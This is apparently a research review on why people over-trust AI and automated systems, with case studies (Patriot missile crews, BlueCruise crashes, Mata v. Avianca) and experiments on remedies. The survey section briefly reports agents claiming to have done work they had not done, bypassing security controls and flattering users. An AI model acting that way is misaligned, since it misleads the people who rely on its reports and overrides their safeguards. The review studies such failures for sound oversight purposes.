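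People can trust an AI system highly without seeing a long record of success. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, tried a tool that uses LLMs to help write systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a question. After about 15 minutes, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 19 rated it at 1 or 2. People who expected the tool to save more time also tended to trust it more, although nobody had completed a review with it. Both answers may partly reflect people's existing general attitude to AI.

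Islam and colleagues conclude that roughly a third of participants would accept summaries without checking them. This goes further than the evidence, because nobody observed whether these 22 people would skip the checks. The evidence also doesn't show that they trusted the summaries too much, because that depends on how accurate the summaries were.

### Failures people have already experienced

*Babysitting AI Agents* surveyed 73 frequent users and found that people took a failure less seriously if they had experienced it, the opposite of what we would expect if agents' failures taught people to be careful. Each participant read about five kinds of failure from a list of 23, such as an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. On five-point scales, people rated a failure they had experienced 0.6 points less severe than one they thought plausible but had never had, and they were about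 0.9 points more willing to delegate again.

The researchers compare this to the description-experience gap, but complacency about rare events is only one explanation. People who have experienced a failure may know how to fix it, and they also rated such failures as easier to notice. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work, and still called the failure only slightly serious, which is reasonable if reversing the changes took a few minutes. The researchers also recruited people who use agents often, so the sample leaves out anyone who had a terrible experience and stopped using them.

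Even if experience gives people an accurate sense of the failures they have had, they may learn little from it about worse ones. Respondents rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most severe failures, but only 5 of 17 people reported having experienced the first and 1 of 14 the second. Across the 23 kinds of failure, respondents expected more severe failures to be harder to notice, so some of those who reported never having had such a failure may have had one without knowing.

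### What self-reports miss

People forget many of the failures they do notice. At the start of the same survey, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific problem with how an agent had carried out a task. When they later read concrete examples, at least one person recognised each of the 23 kinds of failure. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Examples may also lead people to "recognise" things that never quite happened to them, so the true numbers probably lie in between. But a company that only asks its staff whether an agent has ever failed them will probably undercount failures.

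People may also overestimate their own understanding and attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues suspect that too few people admit to becoming less careful for the same reason. The 70% who say they pay close attention can't fairly be compared with the 13.6% of testers who stopped a dangerous command, because these were different people doing different work. Still, the contrast shows why nobody should use survey answers to estimate how many mistakes users will catch.

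Self-reports are more useful for comparing the same person's behaviour across tasks. In the programming study, 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points out of 5 higher on the task where they fixed the defect. A hospital may therefore learn more by asking the clinician whether she checked today's answers more carefully than usual, instead of asking how careful she is.

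Researchers would get the best evidence by combining the methods. They could ask agent users how likely the agent is to complete a particular task correctly, record how closely the users check its work, and later establish whether the work was right. None of these studies did all three on real work, so they provide much more evidence about how checking changes than about whether overconfidence causes the change.

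### Forecasts of progress and beliefs about reliability

The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that experts tend to underestimate AI progress, meaning what the best systems will be able to do by some date. People may still expect too much of AI when deciding whether to deploy it, because that decision depends on how often a particular system will succeed at a particular task.

Someone can be too pessimistic about AI progress and too optimistic about reliability at the same time. The clinician might be astonished when a new model solves a research problem she expected to take another ten years, and still be 99% sure of an answer about two drugs when such answers are right 95% of the time. Her surprise could contribute to her overconfidence. If she judges AI in the way Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model describes, the more a system exceeds her expectations on hard tasks, the more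 she will trust it with tasks that look easy. Underestimating progress can also make people underestimate reliability, for example if they tried a chatbot in 2023, saw it fail and never tried a newer one.

Anthropic similarly argues that people underuse agents by giving them less autonomy than they can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, but only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, not the model's running time, and comes from tests in which mistakes had no real consequences.

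METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. A developer with a cost ratio of 19 needs 95%, so she should give the agent much shorter or easier tasks than she would at 50%, or check its work. She may seem to underestimate the agent even though she is estimating its reliability correctly.

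## Case reports of failures after trusted use

Accident inquiries and court cases, unlike the usage studies, sometimes link what people believed about a system to what they checked and how the work turned out, all on real tasks. But each covers only one event, and investigators usually have to reconstruct the beliefs afterwards.

### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army system that detects, classifies and shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the units destroyed all of them. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. One was a British Tornado mistaken for a missile that homes in on radar, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18 mistaken for a ballistic missile.

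*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a later Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007), traces the crews' confidence to the 1991 Gulf War, when the system seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. This apparent success encouraged a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users also believed the Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

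Success against Scuds was poor evidence for that belief, because hitting a missile is a different task from recognising a friendly aircraft. The Army had better evidence from a series of tests, which had shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not add the warning to crews' training or procedures.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that humans had the final say in both shootings, so the crews could have refused to fire. But crews need a reason to doubt a classification before they will overrule it, and these crews had trained mostly on routine drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre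 all misidentified the F/A-18. Their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single judgement if all three relied on the same automated classification.

Nine of the 11 decisions to fire (82%) were right. By the formula for the deployment threshold, firing at that success rate is worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as destroying a missile is good. That could well be true, since one missile can kill many people, though 11 cases are too few to give a reliable rate. But the crews didn't have to choose between firing every time and never firing. A check that stopped the two mistakes without delaying the other nine shots would have been better than either.

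US Central Command explained the loss of the Tornado differently. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators blamed a fault in the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. They found that the crew that shot it down had fired in perceived self-defence, followed procedures and not been negligent.

Both explanations could be right if the procedures relied too heavily on the system. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces the problem to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. But if any crew following the procedures would have fired, this crew's confidence in the Patriot may have made no difference.

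### A driver who looked away

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel but requires the driver to watch the road. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or swerved.

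The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. But his experience was weak evidence about rare failures. Even if BlueCruise had driven all those miles without a failure, the rule of three would only exclude failure rates above about one in 3,700 miles, which would be an unacceptable crash rate for a human driver.

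The stopped Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford driver was following directions on the console screen. His car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for about one second.

The Ford had a camera to check where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. During those last five seconds, the monitoring system classed him as attentive. The NTSB also thinks the car's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle when travelling at highway speed at night, so the driver was the only reliable safeguard.

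The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to distraction by the screen and overreliance on the automation. It inferred the overreliance from his behaviour because he declined to be interviewed. He had earlier told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

The NTSB's definition of overreliance weakens this inference. It covers using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations it wasn't designed for, so a driver who looks at a screen for too long is overrelying on the system whatever he believes about it. Overreliance in this sense doesn't explain why he looked away. People also look at navigation screens in cars without automation. Comparing how long this driver looked away with BlueCruise on and off would test the inference, but Ford's system recorded drivers' gaze only while BlueCruise was on.

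An earlier crash shows that people may keep relying on a system even after they have seen it fail. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. According to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020), the driver had reported that Autopilot steered towards the same area on earlier trips, and data from the car showed that he had corrected the steering. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) dates these incidents to four days and several weeks before the crash.

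In the final six seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. We can't know what the driver was thinking, but each earlier correction had ended safely. He may have become overconfident in himself and concluded that he would always catch the error in time. Or he may have forgiven errors that did no harm, as people did to some extent in Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment.

### Invented court cases

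In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer named Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and his firm filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he had heard of a new site, assumed it was "like a super search engine" and thought it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". A search engine may find an irrelevant case, but it doesn't normally invent one. Schwartz seems to have trusted ChatGPT because he expected it to work like a search engine, since he had no long record of good results with it.

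Schwartz did not look up every case before filing. He searched for one, and CaseBriefsCo's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* describes his testimony that he couldn't find it but investigated no further. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, which had some basis because his firm had limited access to federal cases through its research service. But his explanation resembles the misreading of unfavourable evidence in Rabin and Schrag's model.

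In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge Castel (2023) found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which their firm was also liable. He punished them for defending bogus cases, avoiding finding out the truth and making misleading statements to the court, not simply for believing ChatGPT. Ambrogi (2023), in *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases*, explains that Castel wrote he might not have sanctioned them if they had come clean soon after their opponents questioned the cases.

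Overconfidence may therefore explain the original filing but not what Schwartz did in the weeks that followed. His testimony describes his belief more directly than anything in the San Antonio investigation, but his penalty could depend on what he said, which gave him a strong reason to tell the court that he had made an honest mistake.

Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of them called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

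New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. However, the 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, 232 more than the database held in late December, so he presumably found many of those older cases later. If he also finds more from recent months, the decline will be smaller than it looks.

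The database also doesn't show how often lawyers trust AI too much. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who often can't get a lawyer. Some of them may have doubted the chatbot and used it anyway. We don't know how many court filings people prepare with AI and check properly. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

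Even a real decline wouldn't prove that people had become more careful. If everyone believes a chatbot's citations are genuine, and a better model fabricates fewer of them, overconfidence shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Failures without a comparison group

People investigate these events because they ended badly, so we can't use the reports to work out how much riskier it is to trust a system. Suppose inquiries into 12 crashes conclude that 10 of the drivers relied too much on automation. If half of all drivers who use the automation rely on it that much, those drivers crash five times as often as the rest. But if five in six do, the same 12 reports would mean that they crash no more often than the rest.

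The Patriot's record has a similar gap. Crews with the same culture presumably fired the nine successful shots, but because those shots succeeded, the Army had no reason to ask whether the crews had trusted the system too much. That culture may explain why nobody stopped the mistakes, but it can't explain why the system misclassified two particular aircraft, since it preceded the successes as well as the failures.

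Even crashes can be missing from the record. Ford told US regulators about 35 incidents involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, and it learned of at least 16 of them from the driver or the driver's representative. The NTSB thinks the regulators' data on such crashes are probably incomplete. To calculate a crash rate, researchers would also need to know how far people had driven with the system on.

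Occasionally a case becomes famous because someone distrusted a system. Horowitz and colleagues describe a Soviet early-warning system that reported five US missile launches in 1983 with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a malfunction. He was right, but this case is also selected for its outcome. We remember his doubt because the alarm was false, and an equally doubtful officer could have ignored a real attack.

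### Warnings that look clear afterwards

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once we know it happened. Hawley writes that the general who requested the Patriot research wanted to understand how the Army had reached a point where the shootings were "almost inevitable". The general had already complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The researchers were therefore explaining a conclusion at least as much as testing it.

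Records made before a failure are more convincing than later memories of what people knew. The Army's tests had found misclassifications before 2003, so the warning was real, though it can seem more obvious in hindsight than it was. To judge whether the Army should have acted on it, we would need to know what other faults the tests had found and how serious each one looked at the time.

Two alerts within half a minute also look ominous when we know that a crash followed. They would mean less if the San Antonio driver often received such alerts on trips that ended safely. Earlier in the trip, the car twice reminded him to hold the wheel, and he responded within two seconds each time, which suggests he had not stopped paying attention altogether.

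Investigators could reduce this bias by giving outside experts the records from several trips, only one of which ended in a crash, and asking them to pick out that trip. If the experts can't, the driver's behaviour was probably less unusual than it seems.

Even investigators who avoid hindsight may find several causes and be unable to tell how much each contributed. Another driver in the NTSB's report, who killed two people in Philadelphia, was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone. The NTSB found that overreliance on BlueCruise had also contributed, but she might have crashed anyway. When a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in 2018, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, along with a design that let him disengage from driving. A better driver-monitoring system might have prevented such a crash without changing the driver's opinion of the automation.

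### Real consequences and organisational pressure

The trials with professionals did not settle whether people become careful enough when a mistake could ruin them or kill someone. These cases show that high stakes don't always make people careful enough. The San Antonio driver was risking his own life, and the lawyers were risking their reputations. However, the case reports leave out people who did check because the stakes were high, so they can't show how much difference stakes usually make.

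Case reports also show pressures that are hard to create in a laboratory. A Patriot crew that thinks a missile is heading for its own radar may die if it hesitates. Not firing could therefore lead to the worst outcome, a possibility that the simple deployment threshold leaves out. Experimenters can impose a ten-second limit, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists, but they can't recreate that danger.

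Schwartz may also have been under more mundane pressures. His firm's research service was limited, which may have led him to try ChatGPT and made its citations harder to check. Once opposing lawyers had questioned the citations, embarrassment about admitting the mistake may explain the cover-up better than any belief about ChatGPT.

In experiments, people usually form their impression of a system from results they have seen themselves, often within an hour. The Patriot crews' confidence rested partly on events 12 years earlier, but many of the operators were probably too junior to have taken part in them. They learned to trust the system from their training and their colleagues. The Army had also gradually automated more of the Patriot's work over its 25-year life, so there may never have been an obvious moment to ask whether it deserved so much trust. Similarly, a clinician who joins a hospital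 where everyone already relies on a chatbot could inherit her colleagues' confidence without having seen the answers it was based on.

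## Tests of remedies

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people understand the system and its reliability. Researchers have tested both kinds, often judging them by whether people accept wrong advice less often. That measure isn't enough, because a remedy that stopped everyone from using the system would also do well on it.

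### Rejecting wrong advice but not right advice

Ibrahim and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. A remedy improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If it reduces both rates by the same proportion, it has only lowered trust overall.

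Suppose a person follows a share r of a system's right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, and neither gains nor loses anything from answers she ignores. If the system is right with probability p, using it is worth pr − α(1 − p)w per answer on average. The table illustrates this formula with invented numbers for 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right | Total value at α = 9 | Total value at α = 19 |
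|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 810 | 80 | 91% | 90 | −710 |
| Lower trust across the board | 405 | 40 | 91% | 45 | −355 |
| Better discrimination | 810 | 40 | 95% | 450 | 50 |

Both remedies halve overreliance. At α = 9, lowering trust evenly also halves the benefit of using the system. At α = 19, it halves the loss, but not using the system would avoid the loss entirely. So either carrying on as before or stopping altogether is always at least as good as lowering trust evenly. Better discrimination makes the system worth using at α = 19, because it raises the share of followed answers that are right to just above the deployment threshold of 95%.

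In practice, people rarely become equally more cautious about every answer. A more suspicious person will probably start by rejecting the answers she already doubted, which raises the share of right answers among those she follows, even if she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To distinguish greater caution from better judgement, researchers can ask people how likely each answer is to be right and check how often right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

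### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people as they make a decision, so that they think instead of following a habit. Medical examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions because they suspected that people form a general rule about whether to follow an AI and rarely examine its individual suggestions.

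The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three out of four meals. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or make their own choice first, depending on the design. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient. The figures for when the AI was right are estimates calculated from the overall results.

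| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | – |
| Simple designs | 8% | 72% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 48% |

Forcing seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They followed wrong suggestions much less often, and correct answers made up nearly all of the difference. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two kinds of design (56% and 57%).

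The improvement is small for high-stakes work. By these figures, the share of followed suggestions that were right rose from about 77% to 81%, which is enough for a cost ratio of about 4. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs also did much worse than people who had no AI, so making them think did not undo the harm of seeing a wrong suggestion.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. When asked on a five-point scale if they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs an average of 3.6 and the simple ones 3.8. That difference could easily be chance, although people also rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that lets its staff choose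 the version they like best may get the less safe one.

### More time for doubtful cases

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) targets anchoring directly. It models an anchored person as someone who combines her own evidence with the AI's answer but gives the answer too much weight. Suppose the AI's answer is worth odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, and her own evidence is worth 4 to 1 against. If she weighs both properly, the combined odds are 4 to 3 against the answer, and she rejects it. If she gives the AI's answer twice its proper weight, its odds are squared to 9 to 1, the combined odds become 9 to 4 in favour, and she accepts it. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, so more time should help.

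In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with 10 to 25 seconds for each student. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious in general. But nobody did the task without AI, so the extra time may simply have helped them work out the answer.

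The second experiment, with 479 people, tested a practical rule that allows people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence is below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise. The AI was right 60% of the time, and participants had some information about the students that the AI lacked. The table shows how participants did when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
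| AI, 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on its confidence | 37.5% |
| AI, time based on its confidence, with a "low" or "high" confidence label | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. The label helped, but no group saw it without the varying time limits, so we don't know whether the limits contributed. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

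Varying the time without explaining why may also have made people less likely to accept the AI's high-confidence predictions. People in that group agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

A bigger problem for high-stakes work is that this rule gives people the least time to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes. The AI was wrong in 30% of its high-confidence cases. People working alone got only 30% of those right, so they might not have caught many of the mistakes anyway, but a specialist might.

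### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence score could help people without changing how long they spend on each decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose between their own prediction and the AI's. For each case, half of them saw a score showing how often the AI was correct about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. The researchers had checked that the scores matched the AI's real accuracy.

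People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as intended, whereas people without scores chose it about equally often at every level. But seeing the scores did not make people's final predictions more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so people who rejected a doubtful prediction replaced it with a guess that was no better.

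A low confidence score, like hedged wording, would still give the clinician a reason to look up the answer. But the scores mainly increased reliance where confidence was high, so they would probably also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer with a high score.

### Explanations

Many researchers hoped that explanations would expose an AI's bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed a weakness in the earlier evidence for this. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have improved their results. Bansal's team therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 users to either judge the tone of beer or book reviews or answer law school admission questions.

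On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When they also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. On both beer reviews and law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations therefore fail the discrimination test, because they made people accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

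For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because people found most of its mistakes easy to spot. Participants may have learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the other answer when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Part of the difficulty is that the AI had correctly judged 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was least confident, so most of the counterarguments for these reviews supported the wrong answer. Explanations written by a person instead of a program did not significantly improve accuracy either.

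*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar problem. People were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though they had become more confident. They would have done far better by copying the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. The test statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

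Explanations may work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations reduce overreliance if checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the chatbot quotes the relevant line of the hospital's drug reference, the clinician can check the answer against it in seconds. A paragraph of plausible pharmacology that doesn't cite a source takes her longer to read and doesn't help her check the answer.

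### Responding to the user's trust

Most remedies treat every user alike, including those who already trust the system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested remedies that depend on how much a person trusts the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

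When doctors disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their last trust rating was high and 8% if the rating was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Participants rated their trust before they saw the next problem, so high trust was not a reaction to the overreliance that followed. This doesn't prove that trust caused the overreliance, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions from different people, and a doctor who knows less may both trust the AI more and find its mistakes harder to spot.

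A randomised comparison tested the remedies on groups of 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. When trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance in both tasks. The sum of the rates at which people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice also fell, which means that they became better at telling right advice from wrong. A forced ten-second pause at high trust had a similar effect on the science questions. When trust was below 5, a supporting explanation made people less likely to reject right advice.

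Giving reasons for doubt every time worked less well than giving them only when trust was high. When the AI was overconfident, giving them every time led to worse decisions at high trust than using no remedy. People may stop reading a warning that always appears, or may learn that it usually accompanies a right answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the approach with a real LLM, Llama 3.1 (8B), and 60 laypeople. At high trust, people accepted 42% of wrong answers with the remedy and 56% without it. At low trust, they rejected 44% of right answers with it and 65% without it. Llama 3.1 (8B) is a small model from 2024, but the result shows that the approach can work with explanations an LLM generates during the session.

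These comparisons at high or low trust are slightly less reliable than they look, because the remedy could change who still reported high trust later in the session, and the people being compared may no longer have been alike. Results also improved in nearly all settings when the researchers counted every disagreement, though by less, which is reassuring.

This remedy would be hard to use in a hospital, because it requires an estimate of how much the clinician trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and similar information, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. People's behaviour might be a better guide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people using an LLM that researchers had supplied with false information. Those who overrelied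 most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task.

A user should trust an AI that is much better than she is at the task, so a remedy triggered by a high trust rating alone could lead her to reject good advice. Ideally, the trigger would be the gap between her trust and the AI's accuracy on that kind of question.

### Teaching people where a system fails

A clinician who knew which questions the chatbot gets wrong would not need a warning on every answer. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of questions where an AI often failed, then taught people to avoid using it for those groups. The training improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model, but not with GPT-3.5 on exam questions.

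In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why teaching people about an LLM's errors had failed. They found that teachable patterns existed, but automatic methods detected them inconsistently. They also argue that people's accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly decide not to trust an LLM and still be unable to answer the question. In their experiment, teaching helped people predict when an LLM would fail, although it had not improved the accuracy of people working with an LLM.

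This is encouraging for the clinician, who only has to know when to look something up, but the patterns may cover few of a good model's mistakes. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if the LLM got at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, five groups met this standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 38% of its errors. Only one group met it for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11% of that model's errors.

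Their standard is also too lenient for high-stakes tasks, as they acknowledge. By the formula for the deployment threshold, using a system is a bad idea whenever its ratio of wrong to right answers is above 1/α. A ratio of one to two is the right limit for α = 2. At α = 99, people should avoid any group with more than one wrong answer for every 99 right ones, and there may be too many such groups to remember.

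Seeing failures can also help without a list of patterns, as it may have in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. But a run of early failures could leave people with lasting distrust, as it did with the insect experts. Training should probably mix failures with successes of the same kind, so that people learn to tell them apart.

A simpler option is to tell people the error rate for each type of task. A clinician would learn far more from separate error rates for routine questions and drug interactions than from an overall accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues note that high accuracy figures increase trust but may not help people tell which cases to trust. None of these experiments directly tested giving people error rates by task type. Results with confidence scores suggest that people would respond to them, but they would not help the clinician choose between two answers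 about drug interactions, because task types are broad.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

If real errors are rare, an organisation could plant false answers for reviewers to find. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 answers a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She comes across a real error about once every 20 working days. If the organisation also plants one error in every 100 answers, she comes across a planted one every two days, which makes errors less unexpected.

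The evidence that planting errors would keep a reviewer alert is indirect. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed more careful immediately after a visible failure, but perhaps only until the next correct task, so the effect of one planted error could fade well before the next. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command didn't measure whether repeated planting improves vigilance, because each tester saw only one such command.

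Researchers could test planted errors as a remedy by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without them, then comparing how many real errors each group catches. They would also need to count the correct answers that reviewers reject, because people who expect planted errors may become too suspicious. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting any better at finding real ones. Any planted error that a reviewer misses has to be removed before it reaches a patient.

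### Whether the effects last

The experiments by Buçinca, Rastogi, Zhang, Bansal and Srinivasan and their colleagues each lasted a single session, typically half an hour or less. They can't show whether any of these remedies still works after several weeks, when the novelty has worn off and users have found ways around it. A clinician who has to give her own answer before seeing the chatbot's might start typing the first thing that comes to mind, and one who has to click to see the answer might click every time.

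A 30-second wait is easy to tolerate for the dozen meals in one part of Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but for a clinician who asks 100 questions a day, it adds up to 50 minutes. Her hospital would be under pressure to remove the wait. Limiting it to questions about drug interactions would save most of that time and keep the protection for questions where a mistake could injure someone.

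## What follows for deployment decisions and human oversight

The remedies tested so far reduce overreliance only modestly, so an organisation can't deploy an unreliable system and count on its staff to catch the mistakes. It has to find out how often the system fails and how many of those failures people catch. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to recommend a drug and dose for each patient, and needs 99.9% of recommendations to be free of serious errors, meaning errors that could injure the patient. In a pilot, pharmacists checked 200 recommendations and found none.

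### Why 200 clean cases are not enough

By the rule of three, 200 clean cases only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, which is 15 times what the hospital can accept. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 clean cases. The table shows what some possible failure rates would mean for the hospital.

| True failure rate | Chance of 200 clean cases | Failure rate after a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors | Catch rate needed to reach 0.1% |
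|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 0.17% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.43% | 80% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.86% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 1.30% | 93% |

Suppose the true rate of dangerous recommendations is 1% and the hospital asks a doctor to approve every recommendation. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about 86 of every 10,000 patients still get one, compared with 100 without her review. The hospital can accept only 10, so she would have to catch 90%.

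The 13.6% is the share of Anthropic's testers who stopped a planted dangerous command while working with a coding agent. It is only an illustration here, because nobody has shown that doctors reviewing prescriptions do equally badly. A doctor might be much better at catching a dose that is ten times too high, and worse at catching a rare interaction she has never heard of, so the hospital needs to measure its own catch rate.

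### Testing on the cases that staff will bring

The pilot is good evidence only about cases like those it included, but its success may lead staff to use the system for patients they would earlier have kept away from it. In the framework of Vafa and colleagues, people might use a model for every question where they think its chance of success is above some threshold, and a successful pilot raises their estimates of that chance.

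Suppose the system fails on 0.2% of routine patients and 5% of patients with kidney disease, who often need different doses. If 5% of the pilot patients have kidney disease, the overall failure rate is 0.44%, and the hospital has a 41% chance of seeing no failures in 200 cases. If that encourages staff to use the system for more patients with kidney disease, until they make up a quarter of the total, the failure rate more than triples to 1.4%, even though the system hasn't changed.

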